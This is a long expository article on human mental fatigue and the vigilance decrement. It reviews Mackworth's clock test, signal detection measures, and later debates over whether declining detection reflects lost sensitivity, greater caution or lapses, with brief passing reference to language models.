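# Performance decline and recovery as signs of human mental fatigue, and what a machine would have to show

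## What mental fatigue is and how performance can reveal it

Mental fatigue is a temporary state, caused by mental work and relieved by rest, in which a person is less able or less willing to keep performing. Most people know it from the end of a long exam or an evening of paperwork. Scientists have studied it since about 1890, when the Italian biologist Angelo Mosso recorded how a finger muscle weakens under repeated work and others began to look for a similar decline in mental work. Much of the later research came from practical worries about factory output around the First World War, bomber and fighter crews in the Second, and airline pilots in the 1970s. Some writers now apply the word to language models, because a model's answers can get worse over a long session. Whether the word fits them depends on what the human pattern consists of.

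Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Gartner and Murphy (1976), in *Pilot Workload and Fatigue*, a survey for NASA, found no consensus among scientists or practitioners, and Earle (2004), in *The construct of psychological fatigue*, still found none. The working definition above leaves out physical fatigue and what Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues, in *Probing sustained attention and fatigue across the lifespan*, call trait fatigue, a tiredness that persists over a long period regardless of what the person has just been doing.

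It also names a cause (mental work) and a remedy (rest) without specifying how the state must show itself. Other definitions do specify this. Irwin, a psychologist at the University of Aberdeen, cites the one used by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive: "a decline in mental and / or physical performance". By that definition every decline is fatigue, so a decline can never be evidence of fatigue. Dickens (2024), in *A Systematic Review investigating the use of current measurement techniques*, defines cognitive fatigue as a state that results in an inability to keep up performance for long. This separates the state from its effect, but it excludes people who are tired and still keep up their performance.

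### Three kinds of sign

Nobody observes fatigue directly. Investigators rely on signs, and these fall into three groups: performance, reported feeling and bodily measures.

Mental fatigue can appear in performance as slower responses, more errors and missed signals. According to *Cognitive fatigability assessment test (cFAST)* (2022), researchers commonly measure the rise in reaction time or the drop in accuracy during a demanding task, or compare the first third of the task with the last.

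Reported fatigue, measured with questionnaires and ratings, responds readily to long work. In *A novel protocol to induce mental fatigue* (2023), 43 of 45 people said they felt more fatigued after a two-hour set of mental tasks, and the other two reported no change. Ratings also vary with the difficulty of the current task. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* (2026), people gave average fatigue ratings of 0.32 in an easy session of one multitasking test and 0.40 in a hard one. On a simple baseline task at the end, the averages fell to 0.27 and 0.26, close to the 0.23 of the opening baseline. So a rating may reflect the present task as much as the hours already worked.

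Bodily measures include brain rhythms and the control of the heart. *Fatigue correlates with the decrease in parasympathetic sinus modulation* (2014) reports that people who felt more fatigued around a four-minute mental test showed a larger drop in the activity of the nerves that slow the heart at rest. Four minutes is very little time for fatigue to build up, and the drop may reflect effort or strain instead.

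The three measures can disagree even when none of them is faulty. Suppose a bookkeeper checks invoices all afternoon on the day before an audit. By five o'clock she feels drained, but her error count is the same as it was at noon because the audit matters and she now reads each line twice. Her heart may beat faster than at noon because of the extra effort, or more slowly because she has sat still for five hours. She has kept up her work by putting more effort into it, which an error count does not measure. The psychologist Robert Hockey called this way of maintaining performance "performance protection."

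Laboratory results resemble the bookkeeper's afternoon. Earle describes a 1928 experiment in which Albert Poffenberger kept people at simple mental tasks for several hours. Poffenberger found no relation between how much their output fell and how much worse they felt, and in some cases output kept rising to the end. *Mental Fatigue Effects on the Produced Perception of Effort* (2022) reviews studies in which people did worse at endurance exercise after a long mental task. They found the exercise harder, but the investigators saw no change in heart and lung function, muscle strength or blood sugar that could explain this.

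### Muscio's objection to fatigue tests

In a 1921 report to Britain's Industrial Fatigue Research Board titled "Is a fatigue test possible?", the psychologist Bernard Muscio concluded that it was not.

A thermometer counts as a test of temperature because people could check it against something else, such as melting ice. A test of fatigue, such as adding columns of figures, needs the same kind of check. The investigator must first know what they mean by fatigue and have another way of knowing that a person is more fatigued at one time than at another. Only then can they see whether the scores change with fatigue.

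Muscio held that investigators could neither say what fatigue meant nor check independently that it was present. He reported the scientific opinion of his day, that fatigue was a build-up of organic poisons in the working organ, but Earle notes that he did not endorse it. He also looked for a characteristic expression of fatigue, a change that would mark its presence, and did not find one. Output was the natural candidate, but while muscles weaken along a dependable curve, Muscio saw far less evidence of such a curve in repetitive mental work.

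Output also depends on motivation. Muscio quoted an observation from 1920 about a man who lifts a weight until he can do no more. Someone tells him they are taking a pound off but adds one instead, and he starts lifting again. His muscles had evidently not reached their limit when he first stopped, so his stopping point did not measure that limit.

Without the independent check, the reasoning is circular, because the investigator infers fatigue from the falling score and then explains the falling score by fatigue. Muscio recommended that "the term fatigue be absolutely banished from precise scientific discussion" and that attempts to develop a fatigue test stop. Gartner and Murphy report that he also proposed giving each component of the idea its own word.

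An earlier study had already found a partial solution to this problem. May Smith (1916), in *A Contribution to the Study of Fatigue*, complained that boredom, swings in zeal and the stimulus of nearing the end all spoil the measurement. She cut sleep to make sure that fatigue was present, whatever the test score showed. But sleep loss and mental work are different causes, and a test that detects the effects of one may miss those of the other.

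The British experimental psychologist Donald Broadbent returned to the question in his 1979 annual lecture to the Ergonomics Society, "Is a fatigue test now possible?" By then there was considerable new evidence, much of it from wartime. *World War II and other historical influences* (Waterson, 2011) quotes his remark in the lecture that civilian life had produced nothing comparable to the military research committees of the 1940s.

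In the best-known wartime work on fatigue, a Cambridge team put pilots through long sessions in a simulated cockpit. According to Earle, the important changes were in how the pilots organised their skill, which a gross measure of output would have missed. The timing between their actions broke down. They let instrument readings drift further before correcting them, without noticing that their standard had slipped, and they attended less to instruments at the edge of the panel. They also tended to blame the equipment for their errors. Investigators after Muscio could therefore look for changes in how a person works as well as a fall in how much they do.

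In 1978 Jean-Claude Sperandio found that air-traffic controllers, at certain levels of workload, stopped making a separate plan for each aircraft and used general procedures instead, which put less load on working memory. Earle counts such shifts among the most valuable signs of fatigue, but controllers may equally simplify because there are more aircraft. Only a comparison at constant traffic could separate the two causes.

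Muscio's demand has still not been met. Pattyn and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice*, write that there is no gold standard for measuring fatigue, and that researchers instead measure a cause, a consequence or a feeling. An experimenter can, however, control the cause and the remedy. Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, describe the usual design, which compares people who work straight through with people who do the same work with breaks. If the difference in performance between the two groups grows during the session, that is better evidence of fatigue than a falling score alone. It does not prove that a particular person is fatigued at a particular moment, which is what Muscio wanted to know.

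### The patterns to look for

Time on task is how long a person has been doing the same task without a break. A decrement is a fall in performance as time on task grows. Researchers have studied decrements most in vigilance, which means watching for rare signals over a long period. This research began with Norman Mackworth's work on radar operators in the 1940s. The vigilance decrement is a fall in signals detected, or a slowing of responses, as the watch goes on.

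A lapse is a trial on which the person fails to respond, or responds very late, even when the signal is clear. Average response times can hide lapses. Someone who answers in a third of a second on nineteen trials and takes four seconds on the twentieth averages about half a second, the same as someone who is slightly slow on every trial.

Recovery is the return of performance after rest or sleep. It is important for identifying fatigue because rest, by definition, relieves it. A decline that persists after any amount of rest is something else, such as injury, forgetting or a lasting loss of interest.

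Transfer is a decline in performance on one task caused by an earlier, different task. Earle explains its importance by comparison with muscles. Repeated work should impair only the muscle that does it, so an effect that spread to unused muscles would suggest a central process. *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* (2023) describes transfer from mental work. After 32 minutes of a demanding memory task, people did worse at pointing with the arm, and the signs of fatigue lasted until 20 minutes after the memory task ended. Because the two tasks have little in common on the surface, the decline is hard to attribute to weariness with one kind of stimulus.

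### Hits, false alarms and two formulas

Many fatigue experiments ask people to say whether a signal is present. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports as signals. A falling hit rate does not show by itself that the observer sees less well, because an observer who becomes more reluctant to say yes will also report fewer signals. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities:

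d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the observer tells signals from non-signals, regardless of how readily they say yes. It is zero when the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, as expected from guessing. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal. It is zero for an unbiased observer, positive for a cautious one and negative for one who says yes readily.

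The figures below are invented. They show one observer at the start of a watch and three ways the hit rate could drop from 84% to 69%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Later: more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later: less able to tell signals apart | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Later: no response at all on 18% of items | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

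The cautious observer has lost no ability, but a supervisor who counted only detections could not tell. The formulas contain no term for lapses, so an observer who stops paying attention to some items, as in the last row, appears both less sensitive and more cautious. When an observer makes no false alarms, z(F) is infinite, and the researcher has to adjust the false-alarm rate before using the formulas.

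### States that resemble fatigue

Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep. It grows with time awake and varies with the hour of the day, whether or not the person has been working. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between arousal, the body's general level of wakefulness, and vigilance, which needs a target to watch for. Low arousal can make a person worse at watching, but they describe the vigilance decrement as a loss of continuous focus on the target.

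Boredom is an unpleasant wish to be doing something else. It can set in within minutes, before much work has been done, and a more interesting task should relieve it without any rest. In practice, boredom and fatigue are hard to distinguish. *Neural fatigue by passive induction* (2023) describes the overlap of fatigue with boredom and motivation as murky and hardly controllable in experiments.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to one repeated stimulus, and the response returns when the stimulus changes. Researchers identify habituation by a list of features, some of which fatigue does not share.

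Practice effects, the gains from repeating a task, improve performance while fatigue worsens it. Steady performance over three hours can therefore mean that neither occurred or that they cancelled out. Schumann and colleagues make a similar criticism of studies of performance across the day, in which the same people repeat a test and get better at it.

### Two families of explanation

One family of theories holds that a limited capacity runs down with work and refills with rest. The other holds that the mind keeps weighing the drawbacks of continuing against the value of doing something else, and puts less into the task as continuing seems less worthwhile. Schumann and colleagues point out that everyday speech reflects both ideas: people talk of recharging their batteries and of being fed up. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory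 so far accounts for the vigilance decrement. Observers can still describe the patterns without choosing a theory, because a decrement, a lapse, a recovery and a transfer are facts about performance over time. The words "less able or less willing" in the definition leave the choice open for the same reason.

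## Laboratory watchkeeping experiments: detection falls as the watch goes on

In the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the small blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to do well, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Mackworth wanted to find the best shift length for a radar operator.

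### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth's test simulated radar watching under controlled conditions. A 6-inch pointer moved like a clock hand around a plain white surface with no numbers or marks. *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, gives the measurements. The pointer moved 0.3 inch every second, but occasionally it moved 0.6 inch, which was the signal. The participants, British military personnel, pressed a key whenever they saw one. The longest watch lasted two hours without a break.

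Double jumps were rare. Shalev reports 12 in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. Both figures can be right if the 12 signals in each half hour all fell within a 20-minute stretch. At 12 per half hour, a two-hour watch contained 48 double jumps among 7,200 pointer movements, or one in 150.

Detections dropped sharply between the first half hour and the second, then declined slowly until the end of the watch. The first drop was about 10 percent, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on the work of American tank crews. A half-hour break brought detections back up.

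Later experimenters copied four features of the clock test, according to See. The task is continuous and lasts at least 30 minutes. The signals are weak, but people who are expecting them can see them clearly. The signals come rarely and without warning, and nothing the observer does affects when the next one comes.

This design holds the task constant. A double jump is as large in the second hour as in the first, so a fall in detections must come from a change in the observer. But by the end the observer has worked and sat still for two hours, has probably grown bored, and has learned how seldom anything happens. The clock test does not separate the effects of these changes, and a count of detections cannot provide the independent check on fatigue that Muscio asked for.

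The curve also does not favour one theory of the decrement. See counts about a dozen major theories and thinks the limited-capacity account has the most support. The American psychologist Warren Teichner (1972) wrote in *Predicting Human Performance III* that psychologists had applied most of the major theories of the previous 25 years to the decrement, and that all of them could account for it. He took this as a sign of how little anyone understood about what happens during a watch.

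### The shape of the curve

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces a 1963 graph on which Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett plotted results from three laboratories. All three had used about 30 signals an hour, and the observers knew where to look. The graph shows one group's detection rate falling from about 85% to about 75%. Another group's fell from about 67% to slightly above 50% after 120 minutes, and the last group's fell from about 72% to slightly above 50% after only 80 minutes.

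The three groups started from different levels and declined by different amounts. The group that did worst at the start detected a smaller share of signals in its first minutes than the best group did at the end of its watch. An investigator therefore can't tell from a single low score whether a person's performance has declined, and needs that person's earlier scores on the same task.

Teichner tried to fit one curve to the results of 37 studies, published between 1950 and 1971, in which people watched for a simple visual signal. The share of signals they detected depended mainly on how well they did at the start, how long the watch lasted, and whether the signal was still or moving. The loss was small for still signals, such as a spot of light, and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer. Teichner assumed, without testing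 it, that tired eyes caused the extra loss. If he was right, part of the decline that Mackworth recorded came from the eyes rather than from attention.

He also thought the evidence was poor. None of the studies met his original standards, so he relaxed the standards. Few investigators had properly measured before the watch how well people could detect the signal, and some participants did much better during the watch than expected from their pre-test results. Most had little practice and took part in only one or two sessions. Some may still have been learning the task while others were losing interest.

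These experiments also show little of the early decline, because investigators usually reported detections in blocks of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and most of the loss occurs in the first 30. Shorter blocks would have contained too few signals. At 12 signals per half hour, a five-minute block contains about two, so one person's score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even so, a later analysis by Teichner, cited by See, found that at least half of the final loss occurred within the first 15 minutes.

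Tasks with more frequent targets allow a closer look at the decline. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, ran two experiments in which a total of 123 people did a target-detection test and a driving-based tracking task at the same time for about 12 minutes. Performance declined even in that short period, but the decline began at different points on different measures, especially when targets came quickly. Everyone in the first experiment had already done the detection test on its own, so they were well practised but not fresh when the 12 minutes began.

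Shalev considers it an open question whether a decline over minutes is the same phenomenon as a decline over an hour. This matters for fatigue because someone who has watched a screen for five minutes has done very little work that could tire them.

### What steepens the decline and what flattens it

In most of these tasks, the signals appear among items that need no response, such as the ordinary steps of Mackworth's pointer. The event rate is the number of items of both kinds per minute. When it goes up, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, and their performance declines more steeply over the watch. Several researchers consider event rate the most powerful stimulus factor.

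*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that performance fell as the event rate rose, even when signals made up the same share of items at every rate. Without that control, people might do worse at faster rates only because signals make up a smaller share of what they see. If a watch contains 30 signals an hour, one item in 10 is a signal at 5 items a minute, but only one in 60 is at 30 items a minute. Loeb and Binford in 1968, and Parasuraman in 1979, therefore adjusted the number of signals to keep the share constant, which in this example would mean 180 signals an hour at the faster rate.

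Detection also depends on the timing of the items. When they come at even intervals, the observer can stop attending between them without missing anything. In 1987, Mark Scerbo and colleagues removed these short rests by making the intervals irregular, and their participants detected fewer signals.

In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), described in *The vigilance decrement*, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows that contained this target, called the signal probability, ranged from 2% to 36%. People detected a larger share of the targets when targets were common, but they also made more false alarms, so part of the gain may have come from people being more willing to report a target.

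Mackie, Wylie and Smith used this effect in 1994 to help sonar operators, whose real signals are extremely rare. They added four artificial targets an hour to simulated four-hour watches on four consecutive nights. According to See, the operators who received the extra targets showed no decrement. A control group did worse at the start of the fourth hour than at the start of the first. The length of the watch alone therefore does not explain the control group's decline. The extra targets may have kept operators interested or taught them to expect a signal, but the result does not show which.

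People detect stronger signals more often, and their detection can be steadier. Loeb and Binford (1963) asked people to listen for a pulse that was 2.1, 3.6 or 5.1 decibels louder than the rest. Listeners missed fewer of the louder pulses, and their detection of them declined less over the watch. Longer signals are also easier to detect. In a 1970 experiment by Warm, Loeb and Alluisi, observers caught fewer than a quarter of signals that lasted half a second and nearly all of those that lasted four seconds. Derek Corcoran and colleagues (1977) made the sounds abruptly louder halfway through a watch, and detections rose for the rest of it. The listeners could evidently still hear and report a signal. This is compatible with fatigue, since a tired person may still notice a loud noise.

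Memory load is how much an observer must keep in mind to recognise a signal. Lanzetta and colleagues (1987) showed people pairs of bars on a screen at 6, 12, 24 or 48 pairs a minute. In one version the signal was that one bar was taller than the other, which people could see by comparing the two. In the other version both bars were taller than usual, so people had to remember the usual height. People detected more signals without the memory demand, and their performance held up until the rate reached 48 a minute. With the memory demand, they began to do worse at 24. Mackworth's clock also relies on memory, because the observer must remember how long an ordinary step is.

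Studies conflict on how task complexity affects the decline. When Jerison (1963) had people monitor three displays at once, their detection began to decline from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, and found little or no decline over several hours, though detection was far from perfect throughout. Training may explain some of the difference between tasks. Fisk and Schneider (1981) gave people several hundred trials, until they could detect some targets automatically, with hardly any effort. Their detection of those targets held steady through the session, and declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate control. The decline measured in novices may therefore not apply to a worker who has done the same inspection for ten years.

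People also tend to do better, and decline less, when they listen than when they look. In Craig, Colquhoun and Corcoran (1976), people detected 53% of signals by ear, 41% by eye and 60% when the same signal came both ways. One reason is that people can look away from a screen but still hear a sound whichever way they face. When Hatfield and Loeb (1968) kept observers so close to the display that they could not avoid seeing it, visual performance rose to the level typical of listening. People on a visual watch therefore probably miss some signals because they are not looking at them.

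### Slower responses

Reaction time is the other common measure of performance on a watch. McCormack (1958) found that people took longer to respond to signals as a 40-to-50-minute session went on. Missed signals have no reaction time, so the average leaves out the moments when the observer did worst.

An experiment by Jenkins (1958) partly avoids this problem. His participants watched a Mackworth-style clock for double steps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the flashes. On average, participants detected the most double steps and made the fewest false reports when they were responding quickly to the lights. Buck reviewed the early studies in 1966 and concluded that slowing and missed signals are indices of a change in "the same psychological variable".

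Teichner disagreed, and left detection times out of his analysis because he thought they implied a different task or process. Jenkins's result favours Buck, but it does not identify the underlying variable. *The vigilance decrement* notes that reactions should slow whether the observer becomes less sensitive or more cautious. Someone who has stopped looking at the display will also miss the double step and respond late to the light.

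Slower reactions also appear in more realistic work. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2013) had 30 ships' officers stand watch in a bridge simulator for eight days, with four hours on duty and eight hours off. The officers took a vigilance test at the beginning and end of every watch, and they were slower and had more lapses at the end.

In other realistic settings, the evidence for a decline is weaker than in the laboratory. Pigeau and colleagues (1995) studied operators who identified aircraft entering Canadian airspace, and added simulated aircraft to the live display to count detections. They found no overall decline with time on watch, and only operators on the midnight-to-7 a.m. shift got worse. See considers this result consistent with the laboratory findings, but it is equally good evidence that competent people doing their normal job can maintain their performance until they are also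 short of sleep.

### Rats, spiders and dolphins

Other animals show a similar decline. Grottick and Higgins (2002) studied a vigilance decrement in aged rats, and Melrose and colleagues (2019) found that the decrement in jumping spiders resembled the human one. Humphrey and colleagues (2019) found that caffeine affected the decrement in jumping spiders. These results count against explanations that rely on something only people have, such as an opinion about how tedious the experiment is.

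A drop in responding does not establish that an animal is tired. A rat that works for food may respond less because it is no longer hungry. A spider that stops turning towards a repeated image may only have habituated to it.

Dolphins are an exception. Ridgway and colleagues (2009) had dolphins listen for target tones, and the animals kept detecting them for 120 hours. The comparison with people is limited because dolphins can sleep with one half of the brain at a time, and because people also decline less on listening tasks. But the result is strong evidence that a long watch does not lead to a decline in every species and every task.

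## What changes in the observer: sensitivity, caution or lapses

An observer who reports fewer signals late in a watch may have lost sensitivity, become more cautious or had brief lapses of attention. Fatigue might well cause the loss of sensitivity or the lapses. Greater caution is weaker evidence of fatigue, because an observer may also become cautious after learning that signals are rare.

False alarms help to tell these changes apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. Lapses also lower both, because someone who is not paying attention reports nothing. An investigator who relies on the two formulas can therefore mistake lapses for lost sensitivity and greater caution, as with the invented figures in the first section.

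Jerison and Pickett drew attention to lapses in 1963. According to *The vigilance decrement*, they emphasised the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display at all. An experimenter can see some lapses, such as when the observer turns their head away. But performance also declines when people listen or feel for signals, and then a lapse may consist only of thinking about something else.

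### A disagreement that began in 1963

Broadbent and his colleague Margaret Gregory were among the first to apply signal detection theory to watchkeeping. In experiments published in 1963, people watched or listened for targets, and the researchers concluded that participants became more cautious over time without becoming less sensitive. This result is weaker than it sounds because detections did not fall in these experiments, so there was no decrement to explain.

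In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion. Their observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses. Sensitivity fell over the watch, even when the observers knew how the pauses were distributed. It also fell in a forced-choice version, where observers must choose between alternatives and cannot decline to report, so caution cannot explain the fall. Lapses still could, since someone who was not looking at the clock during the pause can only guess.

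Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the target was a slightly brighter flash. After every flash, people said whether it was a target and whether they were sure. Broadbent and Gregory again found no fall in d′ and suggested that sensitivity might decline only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. *The vigilance decrement* considers this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had found that sensitivity declined in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were between the two in difficulty.

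The pace of the task was a more likely explanation. Jane Mackworth later used brighter flashes as targets and found that d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly, but not when they came slowly. She also compared the steadily moving clock with the jumping one from Norman Mackworth's original test. Because d′ fell only with the steady clock, the decline in the original test may have had little to do with sensitivity. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment with rows of disks, d′ also stayed level during the session while the criterion rose slightly.

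In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further studies that had applied it to vigilance. He found that observers consistently became stricter over time about reporting a signal, and that this often accounted for the whole fall in detections. When d′ did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%.

### When sensitivity falls

Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies looked for conditions that distinguished studies that found a fall in d′ from those that did not. They classified tasks by the sense involved, the number of sources to monitor, the event rate, and whether the observer had to remember a standard. Parasuraman called a task successive if the observer must compare each item with a remembered standard, as when both bars are taller than usual. He called it simultaneous if everything needed for the judgement is present at once, as when one bar is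 taller than the other. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, though that combination did not guarantee a fall.

Parasuraman tested the classification in two experiments in 1979. In the first, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three blocks of 15 minutes. In the simultaneous task, each sound was a burst of noise, and the target was a burst that contained a tone. In the successive task, each sound was a tone, and the target was a slightly louder one. He kept targets equally likely at both rates, so about one a minute came at the slow rate and two at the fast rate. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests greater caution, but d′ fell only in the group that did the successive task at the fast rate.

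In that experiment, only the simultaneous task required people to hear a tone through noise, so the second experiment used pairs of flashing lights. In the successive version, both flashes became slightly dimmer. In one simultaneous version, one flash was dimmer than the other, and in the second, a small circle appeared inside one of the flashes. Hits fell in all three versions, but d′ fell only in the successive one.

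In 1995, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Judi See and colleagues seemed to show a much more general loss of sensitivity. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies dating from 1980 to 1992. For each condition, they subtracted the sensitivity score in the last period of the watch from the score in the first, then divided the difference by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The result was positive, meaning a loss, in the vast majority of conditions, and averaged 0.71 overall.

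They also separated sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters or numbers. The table gives the average loss for each kind of task, with the number of conditions in brackets.

| Task | Stimuli | Low event rate | High event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous | Cognitive | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
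| Successive | Sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive | Cognitive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Parasuraman's classification predicts a loss of sensitivity only in fast successive tasks. See and colleagues found losses of similar size in fast simultaneous tasks with sensory stimuli, and the largest average loss in slow ones, though that figure rests on only seven conditions. Their results for successive sensory tasks did fit the classification, with the loss predicted by their statistical model rising from near zero at the slowest rate to about 1.0 at the fastest. They concluded that observers do become worse at discriminating, and in many more situations than earlier reviewers had thought.

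### How caution can look like lost sensitivity

A meta-analysis depends on the scores in the studies it combines. In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that sensitivity scores from modern vigilance tasks are largely uninterpretable because people make so few false alarms in them. An observer who grows more cautious should make fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but if the false-alarm rate is already near zero, it can hardly fall further, and only the hits go down noticeably.

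A worked example shows how large the error can be. Suppose each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal. The evidence averages 0 for non-signals and 4 for signals, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so the true d′ is 4. At the start of the watch, the observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds 2.8. Later the observer raises this threshold to 3.3, but nothing else about them changes. Each block of the watch contains 100 non-signals.

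| | Start of the watch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True d′ | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| True c | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Hit rate | 88% | 76% |
| False alarms expected in 100 non-signals | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| False alarms observed | 0 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate after correction | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Apparent d′ | 3.78 | 3.28 |
| Apparent c | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The chance of seeing no false alarms in a block is about 77% at first and 95% later, so zeros in both blocks are the most likely outcome. Because z(0) is infinite, the investigator applies a common correction, counting half a false alarm in each block, which gives a rate of 0.5%. The hit rate has fallen while the false-alarm rate appears constant, so d′ seems to drop by half a unit, even though the observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

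In *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024) confirmed in simulations that such corrections distort d′, and that the number of trials and the difficulty of the task can too. Swets and Kristofferson had already suggested a remedy in 1970, when they advised vigilance researchers to use weaker signals, so that d′ lay between 1 and 2, and to aim for false-alarm rates above 2%.

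Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to produce more false alarms. People saw a stream of words for 12 minutes and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For a second group, some of the other words were lures, names of animals without four legs, which were easy to mistake for targets and appeared just as often. When the researchers counted every response, both groups seemed to become more cautious and less sensitive. When they compared only targets and lures, the second group still became more cautious, but its sensitivity did not fall.

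Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. They objected that the task has three kinds of item, and an observer may use one cutoff to separate objects from lures and another to separate lures from targets, so a d′ computed from lures and targets alone does not describe the whole task. They also argued that the many ordinary words would still drain the observer's resources, even though the analysis left them out. Thomson and colleagues had run the task online, where people could do it anywhere and with anyone present.

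The last objection is now much weaker. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018) report that 130 people did the same word task in a laboratory. The laboratory results matched the online ones when the analysis used corrected measures and measures that make fewer assumptions.

Fraulini and colleagues also pointed out that many zero false-alarm rates distort estimates of caution as well as sensitivity. In the worked example, the true criterion rises by 0.50 but the apparent one rises by only 0.25. But if both estimates are unreliable, the apparent loss of sensitivity is still unsupported. Their broader conclusion, that it is premature to rule out a real loss, is easier to accept. Low false-alarm rates do not affect Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result, and most of the conditions in their experiments produced plenty of false alarms.

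Some measures of sensitivity are more misleading than others. Many researchers use A′ instead of d′, often describing it as free of assumptions about how the evidence is distributed. When McCarley and colleagues simulated observers whose sensitivity never changed, A′ still fell whenever the observer became biased, whether cautious or liberal. The simulated false-alarm floor distorted the measure Az much less when the researchers added half a count to each type of response before calculating it. Az runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, which may be part of the reason. The apparent d′ values in the worked example correspond to Az values of about 0.996 and 0.990, so the false loss nearly disappears on that scale.

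### Separating the changes with psychometric curves

Hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, so they cannot determine sensitivity, caution, lapses and guesses all at once. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, describe a solution, which is to vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report a signal at each strength. The plot is usually an S-shaped curve called a psychometric curve.

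Each kind of change alters the curve differently. If the observer becomes more cautious, the whole curve moves towards stronger signals. If they become less sensitive, the curve becomes less steep, because weak and strong signals produce more similar responses. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because the observer sometimes misses even obvious signals. Guesses raise the bottom, because the observer sometimes says yes when there is almost nothing to see.

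In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), McCarley and Yamani compared psychometric curves from the first and last blocks of a visual task. The 99 young adults they tested became more cautious, lapsed more often and lost sensitivity. This is good evidence that sensitivity can decline during a watch, because the method measures it separately from caution and lapses.

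Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez replied in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* (2022). They fitted the same kind of curve to existing data from 553 people who had reported when an arrow in the middle of a display stood slightly above or below its usual place. The criterion and the lapse rate changed clearly, but sensitivity did not. They attributed the difference to McCarley and Yamani's participants having to remember a standard distance. If that memory became less exact, people would judge less well even though they saw as clearly as before. This agrees with Parasuraman's finding that the loss of sensitivity appears in tasks that require a remembered standard.

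McCarley and Yamani's later experiments gave less evidence that sensitivity declines. Gyles and colleagues (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, had 129 people judge online whether the distance between two marks exceeded a limit. Between the first and last four minutes, they found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for greater caution and only anecdotal evidence, the weakest grade, for lost sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, registered their plan in advance and again found that caution and lapses accounted for most of the decrement.

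The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes the largest new experiment of this kind, with 356 people. To make a loss of sensitivity likely, the researchers hid the marks in moving visual noise and presented 40 trials a minute. They still found decisive evidence against a loss, but people became more cautious and lapsed more often. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier study that had reported a loss of sensitivity, and concluded that its statistical model was wrong.

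Gyles, Yamani and McCarley then tried the approach on a task with numbers. Every 1.5 seconds people saw a column of four three-digit readings and judged which of two overlapping ranges the readings came from. One trial in five was a signal. Over the session, people lapsed more often and, when they lapsed, were less likely to guess that a signal was present. But their estimates of the average reading became more precise. These changes partly offset each other, and the effect on what people reported was modest. An observer can become better at the judgement while attending less steadily, and a single score for the session would not show this.

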